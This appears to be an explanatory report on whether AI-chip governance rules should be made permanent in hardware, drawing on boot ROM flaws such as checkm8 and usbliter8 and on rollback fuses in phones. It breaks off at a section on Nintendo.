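# The cost of unfixable errors when AI safety rules are fixed permanently in hardware

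## What a chip can make permanent, and two ways a permanent rule can fail

An AI chip is a processor built for the large parallel calculations that train and run AI models. Developers install thousands of these chips in data centres. Researchers and officials have proposed building some rules about AI into the chips themselves, because the most capable models depend on them and governments can count physical chips and restrict their sale. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature of an AI chip, or of its housing, that verifies or limits how somebody uses the chip. Its designers must decide how much of it people should be able to change after the chip leaves the factory. An owner who can change the mechanism can remove any limit they object to, but if nobody can change it, its mistakes remain for as long as the chip lasts.

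Makers of ordinary electronics have faced this choice for decades, mostly over the code that starts a device.

### How a device starts

At power-on, a processor has to read its first instructions from a fixed place, the boot ROM. The manufacturer writes the contents of this read-only memory into the silicon, and nobody can rewrite them. Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices* describes a typical sequence. The phone's main processor runs the boot ROM, which checks that the iBoot bootloader came from Apple and then loads it. iBoot then checks and starts the kernel, the core of the operating system. If a check fails, the phone stops and enters a recovery mode, and the owner has to connect it to a computer and restore it to factory settings.

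The check relies on a digital signature, a short value that Apple computes from the exact contents of a program using a secret key. The boot ROM contains a matching public key, which can verify signatures but not create them. If even one character of the program changes, the signature no longer matches. Secure boot is a start-up process in which each stage checks the signature of the next before running it.

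Firmware, the low-level software that controls a device's hardware, sits between the boot ROM and the operating system. A manufacturer can usually update it by signing a new version, although NIST, the US standards agency, says many devices may never get an update.

The first link is unchangeable because each stage checks the next, and nothing runs before the boot ROM to check it. Engineers call this first link the root of trust, which one definition in NIST's *roots of trust* glossary entry describes as "a starting point that is implicitly trusted". If the first stage were in rewritable memory, an attacker who broke into the operating system could replace it with a version that skips the signature check. Every later restart would then load the attacker's code, even after the owner had reinstalled everything else. Read-only memory prevents this, so the next restart begins from the manufacturer's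 code however badly later software goes wrong.

Immutability keeps attackers from altering the root of trust. But if the root of trust is flawed, the manufacturer can't patch the code or replace a stolen key, and owners may have to pull the devices out of service. *TID-220* describes this problem in a catalogue of threats to embedded devices from MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. Researchers have found flaws of this sort in the boot ROMs of older iPhones.

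### What stays adjustable after sale

"Permanent" covers several different things. The simplest case is code in ROM. According to MITRE's *CWE-1310*, an entry in its list of common weaknesses, nobody can repair a vulnerability in ROM code in systems already in use. A corrected chip design helps only the buyers of later units.

Designers can soften this by reserving room for small patches. OpenTitan is an open-source design for a root of trust, and its *Boot, ROM execution and Patching* describes a variant with two ROMs. The base ROM cannot be patched. It checks a signed patch stored in one-time programmable memory and applies it to the second ROM, which contains the code specific to each chip. The patch must be able to change at least 32 places, each up to 32 bytes long, and longer corrections jump to code elsewhere. The designers expect to use patches almost entirely in the factory and advise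 against relying on them in the field. The scheme reduces the amount of permanent code but cannot eliminate it, because the code that authenticates patches cannot itself depend on a patch. The document describes the base ROM as "guaranteed" to be free of bugs, but this is an aspiration, pursued mainly by keeping the code very simple.

A manufacturer can put the same ROM into many products and then use eFuses to record which key each one should accept. *eFuse Manager*, from Espressif, a maker of small wireless chips, describes these as microscopic fuses that a manufacturer "burns" once to store data. The manufacturer usually stores a fingerprint of the key, a short value that in practice no other key will match. Qualcomm's *Enable secure boot* treats a fuse holding such a fingerprint as the primary root of trust. Espressif's *Introduction to Hardware Secure Boot* compares this with a check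 done only in software. A new version of the application can change the key or remove the check if it is only in software, but can do neither if the fingerprint is in a fuse.

Burning a key into the chip fixes who can approve its firmware, but whoever holds the signing key can still approve new firmware for the life of the device.

Fixing a key permanently in a chip also makes a leak of that key very damaging, so designers include spare keys. OpenTitan's *Secure Boot* provides four slots for each of two signature types and lets the manufacturer mark a slot as revoked, but this helps only devices made after the leak becomes known. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, an open-source root of trust for data-centre chips, supports revoking a compromised key and moving to the next. Its ROM specification allows four manufacturer keys of the elliptic-curve type, which leaves room for three replacements.

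Fuses can also hold a minimum version number. This provides rollback protection against an attacker who might reinstall old firmware that has a known hole but still carries a valid signature. In Caliptra, each firmware release carries a security version number *v*, the fuses store a minimum *m*, and the chip will not start any release with *v* < *m*, even if its signature is valid. Burning a fuse is irreversible, so *m* can only go up. The CHIPS Alliance specification requires room for a count of at least 64, which manufacturers are expected to use sparingly. A manufacturer can publish ordinary updates without raising the number, and owners can then still go back to an earlier release. Once the manufacturer has raised it, owners can recover from a bad update only by installing a newer release.

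A physical limit involves no keys or signatures. US export rules of October 2022 included a threshold of 600 gigabytes per second for the link between chips. Nvidia's A100 reached it, so the company offered Chinese customers the A800 instead. HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports* put the A800's link at 400 gigabytes per second, with the other main specifications about the same. An Nvidia spokesperson told Reuters, in a report carried by The Express Tribune, that the A800 met the US test and "cannot be programmed to exceed it". Owners can run any software they like on the chip, but by Nvidia's account no software can restore the missing speed. The limit applies equally to a weapons laboratory and a hospital.

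The last candidate for permanence is the AI model itself. A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, which determine its output. They are normally stored in a file that an operator can replace. A manufacturer can instead build the weights into a chip's circuits, so that the chip runs only that model. The operator can still change the model's instructions and the software that filters its inputs and outputs, but removing a fault from the weights requires a new chip.

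### Escaping a rule and being stuck with it

Imagine a chip whose boot ROM contains one rule, which blocks any training run (the computation that produces a model) above 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Chips working together add up their counts, and all of them stop when the total reaches the cap. Suppose the experts who chose the cap are right about it when the first chips ship.

In the third year, somebody discovers a mistake in the counting code that resets the total to zero under certain conditions. Any owner with moderate skill can now train without limit, so the cap restrains mainly the people who would have obeyed it anyway. The manufacturer understands the mistake within a week and corrects it in the next chip revision, but every unit already sold keeps it. This is an enforcement flaw, an error that lets someone get around a rule that may itself be right, as the cap is here.

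Even if nobody ever finds a mistake in the code, the cap can fail because technology changes. CNAS (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, observes that as chips and algorithms improve, building a model with given dangerous capabilities takes less hardware, and less advanced hardware. Suppose a dangerous model needs 10²⁶ operations in the year of sale, exactly the cap, and that the requirement halves every year, a rate invented for this example. After *t* years the model needs 10²⁶ / 2ᵗ operations, which is an eighth of the cap after three years and about a thousandth after ten, so the chip allows it. Meanwhile, the chip blocks a weather service from training a forecasting model that needs twice the permitted computation, even though everyone agrees the model is harmless.

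This failure is a wrong rule, one that is mistaken or out of date even though the chip works exactly as its designers intended. A wrong rule typically does harm by restricting people it shouldn't, like the weather service. In this example, the same fixed cap is also too loose, because the dangerous model now fits comfortably under it.

To tell an enforcement flaw from a wrong rule, ask whether the chip did what its design specifies. If it did not, engineers need to correct the code. If it did, somebody with authority over the rule needs to change it. The owner's attitude differs too. An owner who is using a bypass will not volunteer to install the repair, so the manufacturer has to make it compulsory. An owner stuck under an obsolete cap would install a new one gladly, and the difficulty is to settle who may approve it. (A bypass of a wrong rule may even do some good, though the relief goes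 only to those willing to break the lock.)

Permanence rules out both repairs, but it also prevents anyone from deleting the rule, which is the serious argument in its favour. A channel that can correct a rule can also delete it, if a thief obtains the signing key or a government pressures whoever holds it.

A designer can make some parts of a chip permanent and leave others changeable. The imagined chip could keep its counting code in ROM and read the cap from signed firmware. The cap could then be updated, but the counting mistake would still be permanent. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), an early statement of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), asks for something close to this division. It requires that no technically viable bypass exist, even through sophisticated physical tampering, unless it destroys the device, and that decision-makers be able to change the rules without new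 hardware. The first requirement is aimed at enforcement flaws and the second at wrong rules. The hard part is meeting both in one device.

### The rules that people have proposed

Most proposals for AI chips favour rules that can be updated. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) list limits on the total computation used in training, restrictions on where a chip may operate, and licences that a chip must hold to run certain large computations. They want rules to be updatable so that outdated ones don't build up, and suggest that a chip might stop working unless it installs new firmware every three months or so. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) describes an operating licence as a key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically, without which the chip stops working. CNAS also imagines changes to export regulations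 reaching chips as a software update. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes location checks that would let owners show that their chips have not ended up with restricted buyers. Some ideas are less adjustable, such as selling chips in fixed sets and narrowing their bandwidth, which are both included in rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*.

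Even an updatable rule needs a permanent layer beneath it to check the updates. Petrie and colleagues name OpenTitan and Caliptra as designs developers could extend for this purpose. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025) lists AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia as founding companies. A flaw in the permanent layer could survive every revision of the rules above it.

No manufacturer is known to have sold an AI chip with a permanent safety rule about what its owner may train. The closest example is perhaps the A800, which Nvidia built with a slower link to fit under an export threshold. So the evidence has to come from flaws in boot ROMs, years of experience with version fuses and locked game consoles, and attack contests and formal proofs carried out before release. It also comes from cryptographic flaws that affected devices both with and without updates, and from limits on use that manufacturers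 have built into chips for commercial and political reasons. Theory and the judgement of chip designers fill some of the remaining gaps.

Each of these differs from the AI case in an important way. A boot ROM typically enforces one narrow rule, to run only code signed with the right key, and most phone buyers don't object to it. Its history is therefore useful evidence about flaws in enforcement but not much about wrong rules. The likely attacker is also different. Secure boot on a phone mostly protects the owner from strangers, whereas a rule on an AI chip would restrain the owner, who holds the device and may be a large company or a state. CNAS warns that commercial versions of these security features are not typically designed to resist a well-resourced attacker with physical access. Consoles are a closer match because the attacker is often the owner, but one with a hobbyist's budget.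 For wrong rules, the history of AI policy can show how quickly thresholds go out of date, but those thresholds were in laws and regulations that officials could amend.

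## Case reports: flaws found in permanent start-up code

The best-known flaw in a boot ROM is checkm8, which a researcher known as axi0mX published with working code on 27 September 2019. It is a "use-after-free", a mistake in which a program releases a piece of memory but keeps using it, so an attacker can plant data there. Exploiting it lets an attacker start software that Apple never signed. Hatleback, Dormann and Manion, writing for the CERT Coordination Center, a US clearing house for reports of security flaws, list Apple's A5 to A11 chips as vulnerable. Those chips are in iPhones from the 4S to the X and in some iPads, watches, iPods and Apple TVs. The only certain remedy they could offer was replacing the device.

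Apple had corrected this mistake in its newer chips before it became public, but those chips had a different one. On 18 June 2026 the security research firm Paradigm Shift published usbliter8, an exploit that defeats the boot ROM's checks on the A12 and A13 and on two related chips, the S4 and S5. *usbliter8 Brings Unpatchable BootROM Exploit to Apple A12 and A13 Devices* (Paganini, 2026) lists as affected the iPhone XS, XS Max and XR, the iPhone 11 series, the second-generation iPhone SE, three iPads, three Apple Watches and the HomePod mini speaker. Some iPad Pros with variants of the A12 may also be vulnerable, though Paradigm Shift had not demonstrated the exploit on them.

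The flaw in Apple's A12 and A13 chips lies partly in a USB controller designed by another company, Synopsys, which under some conditions stores incoming data in the wrong part of memory. A memory-protection unit could have contained the error, but the boot ROMs in these chips leave it switched off. According to MacRumors' *Apple's A12 and A13 Chips Facing New Unpatchable Exploit*, the A11 and A14 are unaffected because the A11's USB code happens to correct the controller's error and the A14's boot ROM sets the protection properly. A formal proof of the boot code could miss an error like this if it assumed the hardware worked correctly.

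The A13 also has a feature that detects some kinds of memory tampering. MacRumors describes the attack on the A12 as relatively straightforward and the one on the A13 as a lengthy process, so the extra defence slowed the researchers down. But once they published working code for both chips, other people no longer had to repeat that effort.

### Industrial controllers and Qualcomm chips

The Siemens S7-1500 is a family of programmable logic controllers, the industrial computers that run factory machinery. Siemens' *SSA-482757* (January 2023) announced that affected models "do not contain an Immutable Root of Trust in Hardware". This flaw is almost the reverse of checkm8, because too little of the start-up process was permanent. The controllers use a separate security chip to help decrypt their firmware, but no permanent code first checks the firmware's signature. An attacker with physical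 access to a controller can therefore replace the start-up software.

Red Balloon Security found the flaw, and its *Critical Architectural Vulnerabilities in Siemens SIMATIC S7-1500 Series* reports that someone with physical access to a single controller can produce altered firmware that more than 100 models will accept. MITRE attributes this to secret key material that is identical in every device. To install the firmware on a second controller, the attacker needs either physical access to it or a separate flaw that can be exploited over the network. Siemens' advisory stresses that the attack requires physical tampering, which is true for the first controller but not necessarily for the others.

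Attackers could change the start-up software on Siemens's devices, and Siemens could not repair the check because the missing part was hardware. In 2019, Red Balloon had found a similar flaw in Cisco's Trust Anchor module, the root of trust in Cisco's network equipment, that let an attacker persistently alter the root itself. Both cases are evidence for a permanent first stage. They also show that a root of trust can be vulnerable to attackers even when the manufacturer cannot fix it.

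Qualcomm's case is closer to Apple's. In April 2026, researchers at the Russian security company Kaspersky presented a flaw in the boot ROM of seven series of Qualcomm chips used in phones, tablets, car components and industrial devices. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *KLCERT-25-012* (2026) classes it as a "write-what-where" condition, which lets an attacker choose both what to write to memory and where. The attacker can then bypass secure boot and run code with the highest privileges. Kaspersky reported the flaw to Qualcomm in March 2025, and Qualcomm acknowledged it the next month (Kaspersky, 2026). Other Qualcomm chips may also have it.

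The table compares the four cases, drawing on Hatleback and colleagues, Paganini, Siemens, Red Balloon Security and Kaspersky. The years run from when the first product went on sale to public disclosure and are approximate for Siemens and Qualcomm.

| Case | Kind of flaw | Devices | First sale to disclosure | Access an attacker needs | What the maker could still do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| checkm8 (September 2019) | The boot ROM goes on using memory it has given up | Apple A5 to A11, including iPhone 4S to X | 8½ years for the A5, under 2 for the iPhone X | The device in hand, a cable and recovery mode | Correct new chips; keep user data behind a separate processor |
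| usbliter8 (June 2026) | The USB controller misplaces data and the boot ROM leaves memory protection off | Apple A12, A13, S4 and S5, including iPhone XS to 11 | Nearly 8 years for the A12 | The device in hand, a cable, recovery mode and a small circuit board | Point owners to the A14 and later; keep user data behind a separate processor |
| Siemens S7-1500 (January 2023) | No permanent code checks the firmware, and all devices share key material | More than 100 models of industrial controller | About 10 years | Physical access to one controller; for others, physical access or a separate network flaw | Sell corrected hardware; advise customers to lock up old units |
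| Qualcomm (April 2026) | Recovery code lets an attacker write chosen data to a chosen place in memory | Seven chip series in phones, cars and industrial devices | About 12 years for the oldest | A few minutes with the device | Correct future designs; advise on physical security |

Three of the four cases involve a recovery mode. Apple's phones have one in which the boot ROM accepts software over a cable, and an attacker has to put the phone into this mode to use either checkm8 or usbliter8. Qualcomm's chips have an equivalent for repairing phones that will not start. MITRE's catalogue lists another flaw, in the recovery mode of the processor in the Nintendo Switch games console. Recovery modes probably recur in these cases because their code has to process whatever arrives over the cable, which takes more complicated code than checking one signature on one file and gives an attacker a way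 to send it input. At least the first part of that code has to be in ROM, because it has to work when everything else on the device is broken.

A recovery mode would make an AI chip harder to brick with a bad update, but it would also add permanent code that could be wrong.

### What the flaws did not give away

News coverage accurately called each of the Apple flaws "unpatchable", but they turned out to be less serious for most phone owners than that sounds.

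All of these attacks begin with physical access to the hardware. For checkm8, someone has to plug the phone into a computer as it starts. The usbliter8 attack also requires a small microcontroller board. Infosecurity Magazine's *Unpatchable BootROM Flaw Impacts Apple A12, A13 Chips* notes that this requirement limits broad abuse and concentrates the risk on seized, stolen or unattended devices. Kaspersky is less reassuring about Qualcomm's chips. It estimates that an attacker needs a few minutes, and points out that phones spend time in repair shops and chips pass through many hands before they are sold.

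The official severity scores reflect this. The CERT Coordination Center gave checkm8 a base score of 5.6 out of 10, and Siemens gave its own flaw 4.6 on a later version of the same scale. Such scores would mean little for an AI chip if the attacker owns it and has physical access from the day of delivery. An AI company that wanted to bypass the safety rules on ten thousand chips would have to repeat such an attack on each one, perhaps after every restart. That would be tedious but feasible for an organisation with engineers and a strong motive. Phones offer a partial precedent. Paganini writes that checkm8 enabled years of jailbreaking, in which people remove the manufacturer's limits from a device, usually their own.

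User data on the phones was better protected than the signature check. In 2013 the security firm Trail of Bits used an earlier boot ROM flaw to guess passcodes quickly and read people's data. Apple has since added the Secure Enclave, a separate processor that manages the encryption keys for user data and slows down repeated guesses. Trail of Bits' *Tethered jailbreaks are back* recounts that Apple's designers planned for a possible further boot ROM exploit. If an attacker puts the phone into a less secure state meant for debugging, the Secure Enclave changes a key that the encryption depends on, making the existing data permanently unreadable. Hatleback and colleagues concluded that an attacker with checkm8 but without the owner's PIN or fingerprint could not reach data protected by the Secure Enclave. The oldest phones on the checkm8 list, such as the 4S, have no Secure Enclave. Paradigm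 Shift has not shown a way into the Secure Enclave with usbliter8 either, though the firm warns that control of the boot ROM gives attackers new ways to try.

Apple could limit the damage because it had not made everything depend on one piece of permanent code. The rule that these phones run only software signed by Apple failed completely, but the rule that they show data only to someone with the passcode mostly held. An AI chip could do the same by keeping something valuable, such as the key that decrypts a model's weights, in a second processor with its own start-up code. A flaw in the main boot ROM would then let the owner run unapproved software, but would not automatically give the owner access to the key. The second processor would not stop an owner from training a new model with their own code and data, however, because they would not need anything stored in it.

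Several other measures reduced the harm without touching the ROM:

- Restarting clears the attack. Changes made with checkm8 do not survive a reboot, so a compromised phone goes back to Apple's software. Kaspersky cautions that malicious software on a Qualcomm device can fake a restart, and recommends cutting the power completely or letting the battery run flat.
- Owners can choose a stronger secret. Trail of Bits advised people to replace a six-digit passcode with a longer one that includes letters, because an attacker still has to guess it.
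- Software can look for after-effects. Trail of Bits could not detect the use of checkm8 itself, but could usually recognise a phone that somebody had jailbroken.
- Different keys in each device limit how far a break spreads. Red Balloon recommended this to Siemens, together with a signature check at start-up and checks on the software while the controller is running. An attacker who took one controller apart would then learn much less that worked on the next.

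Siemens also told customers to keep the controllers in locked cabinets. The flaw seems to have caused little trouble so far. CIRCL's vulnerability database entry, *CVE-2022-38773 (GCVE-0-2022-38773)* (2023), includes an assessment from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that lists no exploitation as of April 2025.

Most of these measures work only if the owner cooperates. If the owner welcomes the flaw, the designer can rely only on separate processors, different keys and inspection by someone else.

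### Why only new chips removed the flaw

Apple began selling phones with the corrected A12 in September 2018, a year before checkm8 became public. When it did, six iPhone models were free of the flaw (the XS, XS Max, XR, 11, 11 Pro and 11 Pro Max), but Apple was still selling new devices that had it, including the iPhone 8 and some iPads and iPods. To correct these, Apple would have had to make new masks, the templates used to print a chip's circuits, and then release new versions of the products. Trail of Bits thought this unlikely, because Apple had not released a corrected iPhone 4 after the boot ROM flaw of 2010.

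Trail of Bits urged journalists, activists and politicians to move to a phone with an A12 or later chip. The advice was sensible, but everyone who took it that year moved to a phone with the usbliter8 flaw, which the public learned about almost seven years later. All six models that were safe from checkm8 are on the usbliter8 list.

The same overlap happened again in 2020. Apple's A14, which is not vulnerable to usbliter8, reached customers in October, and a few weeks later Apple launched the HomePod mini, a new product containing the flawed S5. Manufacturers often put older chips into cheaper products, so a flawed chip can keep shipping after a corrected one arrives. People also keep using the devices they own. The full title of TechSpot's *The first unpatchable iPhone exploit in six years targets chips* (2026) adds that the vulnerable chips still run Apple's latest iOS. The flaw stays in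 use for as long as the buyer of the last flawed unit keeps it, however early the corrected chip came out. A regulator counting on a corrected AI chip would therefore need to know when sales of the old one end.

Siemens already had corrected hardware for several models when it announced the flaw in an advisory on 10 January 2023. It revised the advisory five times over the next two years, adding models as new hardware became available. By 14 January 2025 it listed 38 corrected versions, not counting the ruggedised variants of each, and was still working on others. For controllers already in factories, the entry reads "Currently no fix is planned". These figures show how fast Siemens redesigned its products, not how many old controllers its customers have replaced. Factory equipment can run for decades, so replacement may be much slower.

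Qualcomm also plans to correct its flaw in future chip designs, according to OffSeq's *Breaking down the new Qualcomm chip vulnerability*, a summary of Kaspersky's findings. Some of the affected series date from the mid-2010s, and manufacturers must already have stopped supporting many of the devices that contain them.

Magnet Forensics, which sells phone-unlocking tools to investigators, sued Paradigm Shift over the usbliter8 exploit in July 2026, and a judge ordered the exploit taken offline (Chawake, 2026, *usbliter8 lawsuit forces ‘unpatchable’ iPhone hack offline*). The code had been public for weeks by then. The order made it harder to find but left every A12 and A13 device as vulnerable as before.

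### What case reports leave out

Case reports cover only flaws that somebody looked for, found and decided to publish. Nobody publishes a list of the boot ROMs that experts examined without finding a flaw, so we cannot use these cases to estimate what share of boot ROMs contain a serious mistake.

The iPhone offers a partial way round this problem because the list of models Apple has sold is public. The 2010 flaw affected the iPhone 3GS and iPhone 4, checkm8 affects the 4S to the X, and usbliter8 affects the XS to the 11 series and the second-generation SE. Every iPhone that Apple introduced from mid-2009 to mid-2020 therefore has a publicly known boot ROM flaw. This happened even though Apple had ample money and expertise, the code was small, and the company knew it could never correct it.

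We can't apply that rate to every chip. iPhones are popular and valuable targets, so hobbyists, criminals and companies that supply the police all search them for flaws, whereas an obscure controller might go twenty years without anyone looking. A lack of reported flaws in the controller is therefore little evidence of its quality. An AI chip that enforced a limit on training would be more like the iPhone, since many capable people would have a reason to break it.

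We should also probably wait a few more years before concluding from the good record of Apple's newer chips that Apple has solved the problem. Phones with the A14 had been on sale for less than six years when usbliter8 appeared, and the A12's flaw took nearly eight years to become public.

Public case reports omit flaws that their finders keep secret. MacRumors' *Lawsuit Filed After Apple's A12 and A13 Chips Hit With New Unpatchable* (2026) covers the lawsuit over usbliter8, in which Magnet Forensics alleges that the published flaw was substantially the same as one a former employee had worked on there before joining Paradigm Shift. No court has yet established whether the former employee misused trade secrets. But if Magnet's description of its own work is accurate, it was studying the flaw privately while the public believed that the A12 and A13 were sound. Trail of Bits suspected something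 similar about checkm8 in 2019, saying it would not be surprised if Cellebrite, another maker of forensic tools, had already been using it.

The "first sale to disclosure" figures are therefore upper limits on how long it took somebody to find each flaw, and the real time could be much shorter. A delay between discovery and disclosure would be serious for an AI rule, because a company or state that found a bypass would have strong reason to keep it secret, and the officials relying on the rule would go on believing that it worked.

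Case reports also give little information about damage, because they describe what an attacker could do with a device and almost never state how many people have done it.

### Whether AI has reached boot code

AI tools now find software flaws quickly enough to make permanent code riskier, though none of the following examples involved a boot ROM. Microsoft used its Security Copilot, an AI assistant for security work, to help find several flaws in three open-source bootloaders, GRUB2, U-Boot and Barebox. The company estimated that the tool had saved about a week of work. These bootloaders run early in the start-up process but after the boot ROM, and their maintainers can patch them. In May 2026, according to Cult of Mac, researchers used Anthropic's Mythos model to help build a working exploit for Macs with Apple's M5 chip in five days. The exploit gave a program more privileges within the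 operating system than it should have had. Binarly's *Can AI Hack Firmware?* (August 2026) evaluates language models on flaws in UEFI, the start-up firmware of ordinary PCs, which manufacturers can also update.

There is no known documented case of an AI system finding a new flaw in a boot ROM. This absence is weaker evidence than it would be for ordinary software, because so much boot ROM research stays private.

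*AI-Accelerated Vulnerability Discovery*, from Arteris, a company that sells chip-design technology, gives a reason to expect AI to find flaws in hardware later than in software. Language models learn from public examples, and far fewer hardware designs than programs are public. Arteris counts 395 million public repositories on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and fewer than 900 archived designs on OpenCores, a collection of open-source hardware. The argument seems right for errors in a chip's circuits, and would apply to the USB controller behind usbliter8. It is much less convincing for the mistake behind checkm8, because a boot ROM contains an ordinary program, usually a short one, which a model can read like any other once somebody has extracted a copy.

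A boot ROM also stays the same while the tools for examining it improve. Apple finished the A12's boot ROM in 2018 or earlier, and people will be able to search it for flaws with whatever AI systems exist in 2030. Manufacturers can use AI to search their own code too, but for a boot ROM they have to do it before the chip goes to the factory, with the tools available at the time.

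## Observed fleets: fuses that stop a device going back to old firmware

A manufacturer can usually patch a security hole in its firmware, unlike one in the boot ROM, but the old version's signature remains valid. An attacker who can reinstall that version can exploit the hole again.

Installing old firmware can help an attacker even when a phone has current software. The Android Open Source Project's *Use Verified Boot* gives the example of an attacker who has broken into the core of the operating system but loses control whenever the phone restarts. That attacker can install an older, vulnerable version of Android, restart into it and use its flaws to plant malware that survives restarts. They can then disable updates, so the phone never receives a fix.

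Rollback protection stops a device going back to old firmware by refusing any release whose security version is below a stored minimum, as Caliptra does. XDA Developers' *Android Oreo’s rollback protection required on phones launching with Android Pie* reports that rollback protection became compulsory for phones launching with Android 9. The minimum is useful only if an attacker can't lower it. Under Android's rules, the storage should be tamper-evident but need not be fuses. Fuses are stricter because nobody, including the manufacturer, can lower a number stored in them.

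### A counter with four fuses

Imagine a device with four fuses for its version counter. The minimum version equals the number of burnt fuses, so it starts at 0 and can never go above 4. The manufacturer raises a release's security version only when it wants to shut out everything older. The device's history might go like this:

| Release | What changes | Security version | Fuses burnt afterwards | Releases the device will start |
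|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Factory firmware | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 1.1 | New features | 0 | 0 | 1.0, 1.1 |
| 1.2 | Closes a hole | 1 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 2.0 | Closes a second hole but drains the battery | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 2.1 | Corrects the battery fault | 2 | 2 | 2.0, 2.1 |
| 3.0 | Closes a third hole | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |
| 4.0 | Closes a fourth hole | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |
| 4.1 | Closes a fifth hole | 4 | 4 | 4.0, 4.1 |

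Release 1.1 burns no fuses, so an owner who dislikes it can go back to 1.0. Release 1.2 burns the first fuse, after which the device rejects both earlier releases.

Release 2.0 is the bad update. The device's owner would like to return to 1.2, which had the second security hole but not the battery fault. However, the security version of 1.2 is 1 and the minimum is now 2, so the owner has to live with the fault until the manufacturer finishes 2.1. The manufacturer's only other option is to take the code of 1.2, close the second hole, mark the result as security version 2 and sign it again.

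By release 4.0, the fuses have run out. The manufacturer can still publish updates, but they must all carry version number 4, so the device can't block a return from a later release to 4.0. When release 4.1 fixes a fifth vulnerability, an attacker can reinstall 4.0, which still has it.

Real counters vary widely in size. Microchip's *Anti-Rollback Counter* describes one with 255 fuses. In *Anti-Rollback Implementation Options for i.MX6ULZ*, a question on chip maker NXP's forum, ltoch counted room for only four version upgrades on that chip and judged this too few for a long-lived product. Nordic Semiconductor's *Downgrade protection* warns that each counter increase takes up a new slot in storage that must also hold other data, such as key fingerprints.

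When the fuse burns also matters. If release 2.0 had crashed at every start instead of draining the battery, and the second fuse had already burnt, the device would have had no release it could run. Jain explains in *OTA Updates Framework* that Espressif's chips avoid this by keeping the previous release in a second area of memory. If the new release crashes before it has confirmed that it works, the device returns to the previous one. The fuse burns only after the confirmation. Jain suggests that the best test is whether the new release can reach the update server, because a device that can do so can also receive the next correction.

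A trial period would catch the crash but probably not the battery fault, which might take a week to notice. Espressif's customers also have to switch on both features before they sell the device, because the bootloader implements them and cannot be updated once the device is in use.

### Google's way back to Android 12

When Google released Android 13 in August 2022, it warned owners of the Pixel 6, 6 Pro and 6a that they could not return to existing releases of Android 12 once they installed it. 9to5Google's *Pixel 6 series can’t go back to Android 12* quotes the reason Google gave at the time, a security vulnerability in the earlier bootloader. Installing Android 13 replaced the bootloader and raised the phone's rollback counter. This was unusual, because owners can generally reverse an Android update if they are willing to erase the phone.

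Most owners would never have wanted to go back to Android 12, but app developers did, because they need to test their apps on older versions. *Developer Support images for Pixel* describes the special Android 12 releases that Google gave them on 29 August for the Pixel 6 and 6 Pro. Each one combines the old operating system with the corrected bootloader and the higher counter value. A phone on Android 13 accepts it because the release's counter value is no lower than the phone's own.

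This is the second way to recover from the bad update in the example. Google could restore much of what owners had lost without reopening the vulnerability, but it had to do so itself because nobody else can sign Pixel firmware. The fix was also partial, because the special releases don't receive the usual security updates and Google advises against them for general use.

### What happened to OnePlus phones

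In January 2026 the Chinese phone maker OnePlus blocked downgrades with much less explanation. Android Authority's *New OnePlus updates can permanently lock your phone's software future* (2026) reported on 19 January that new releases of ColorOS, the version of Android on OnePlus phones in China, burnt a fuse when installed. The reported models were the OnePlus 13, 13T and 15 and the Ace 5 and Ace 5 Pro. OnePlus had given no public warning and had reportedly removed its official packages for returning a OnePlus 13 to older software.

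Users reported that installing older software, or an unofficial version of Android built before the change, left the phone unable to start. According to a forum post quoted in 9to5Google's *OnePlus update starts bricking phones when you try to install older software*, the usual repair tools no longer worked either. Android Central's *OnePlus will brick your phone if you rollback* mentions one OnePlus 13 owner who needed a new motherboard.

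OnePlus replied on 27 January in an email to Android Authority. It said it had "temporarily paused" downgrades to strengthen security and would restore them in its next routine update. Until then, customers who wanted to downgrade could contact its support service. According to Android Authority's *Here's why OnePlus bricked your phone when you tried downgrading it* (2026), the company confirmed that the statement also covered phones running OxygenOS, its software for other countries.

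OnePlus has confirmed that it deliberately blocked downgrades for security reasons and that the block also affected phones outside China. In its statement, the company did not mention a fuse or confirm that any phone was beyond repair. It named builds beginning 16.0.2, whereas users had named builds beginning 16.0.3, and nobody has publicly explained the difference.

The evidence for the fuse is weaker than the number of headlines suggests. The reports come largely from one discussion on XDA, a forum for people who modify their phones, and from DroidWin's *OnePlus Android 16 Anti Rollback is Here!*, which spread it. The account is plausible because a fuse would explain why repair tools failed, and other manufacturers use fuses in the same way, but the three outlets that repeated the thread don't independently confirm it.

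DroidWin asked why a measure meant to improve security should be temporary. A burnt fuse is permanent, but the block on downgrades could still be temporary if OnePlus meant to do what Google did and sign older software again with a higher version number. DroidWin later reported that OnePlus was gradually releasing downgrade packages for OxygenOS 16. It is unclear whether these would start on a phone whose fuse had already burnt, and they would not by themselves revive a phone that was already bricked.

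Some owners responded by avoiding the update. Android Authority advised readers who cared about unofficial software not to install the affected builds. DroidWin gave the same advice but admitted that nobody can safely put off security patches for long. A fuse protects only the devices whose owners install the release that burns it, and people who fear that an update will permanently take something away have a reason to stay on firmware with known security flaws.

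### Two kinds of fuse in a Samsung phone

Samsung's *Hardware-Backed Security* describes two kinds of fuse, though DroidWin compared the OnePlus fuse to just one in Samsung's Knox security system. Rollback prevention fuses store the lowest bootloader version the phone will accept, like the counters above. The Knox Warranty Bit is a single fuse that burns when the phone runs software Samsung has not approved, or runs with a critical protection switched off.

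The owner of a phone with a burnt Warranty Bit may be able to keep using it after a factory reset, but permanently loses Samsung Pay and the ability to set up a separate work profile. Any data encrypted with keys tied to the device also becomes unreadable. Employers can therefore refuse a phone that somebody once tampered with, even if it now looks clean.

The fuse makes a permanent record, but software and other people determine most of what happens as a result. This limits the harm if the fuse burns by mistake, although the owner still can't clear the record. An AI chip could likewise record that it had once run unapproved firmware and keep working. The record would help an inspector but would not stop the owner from training a model.

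### Nintendo's running count

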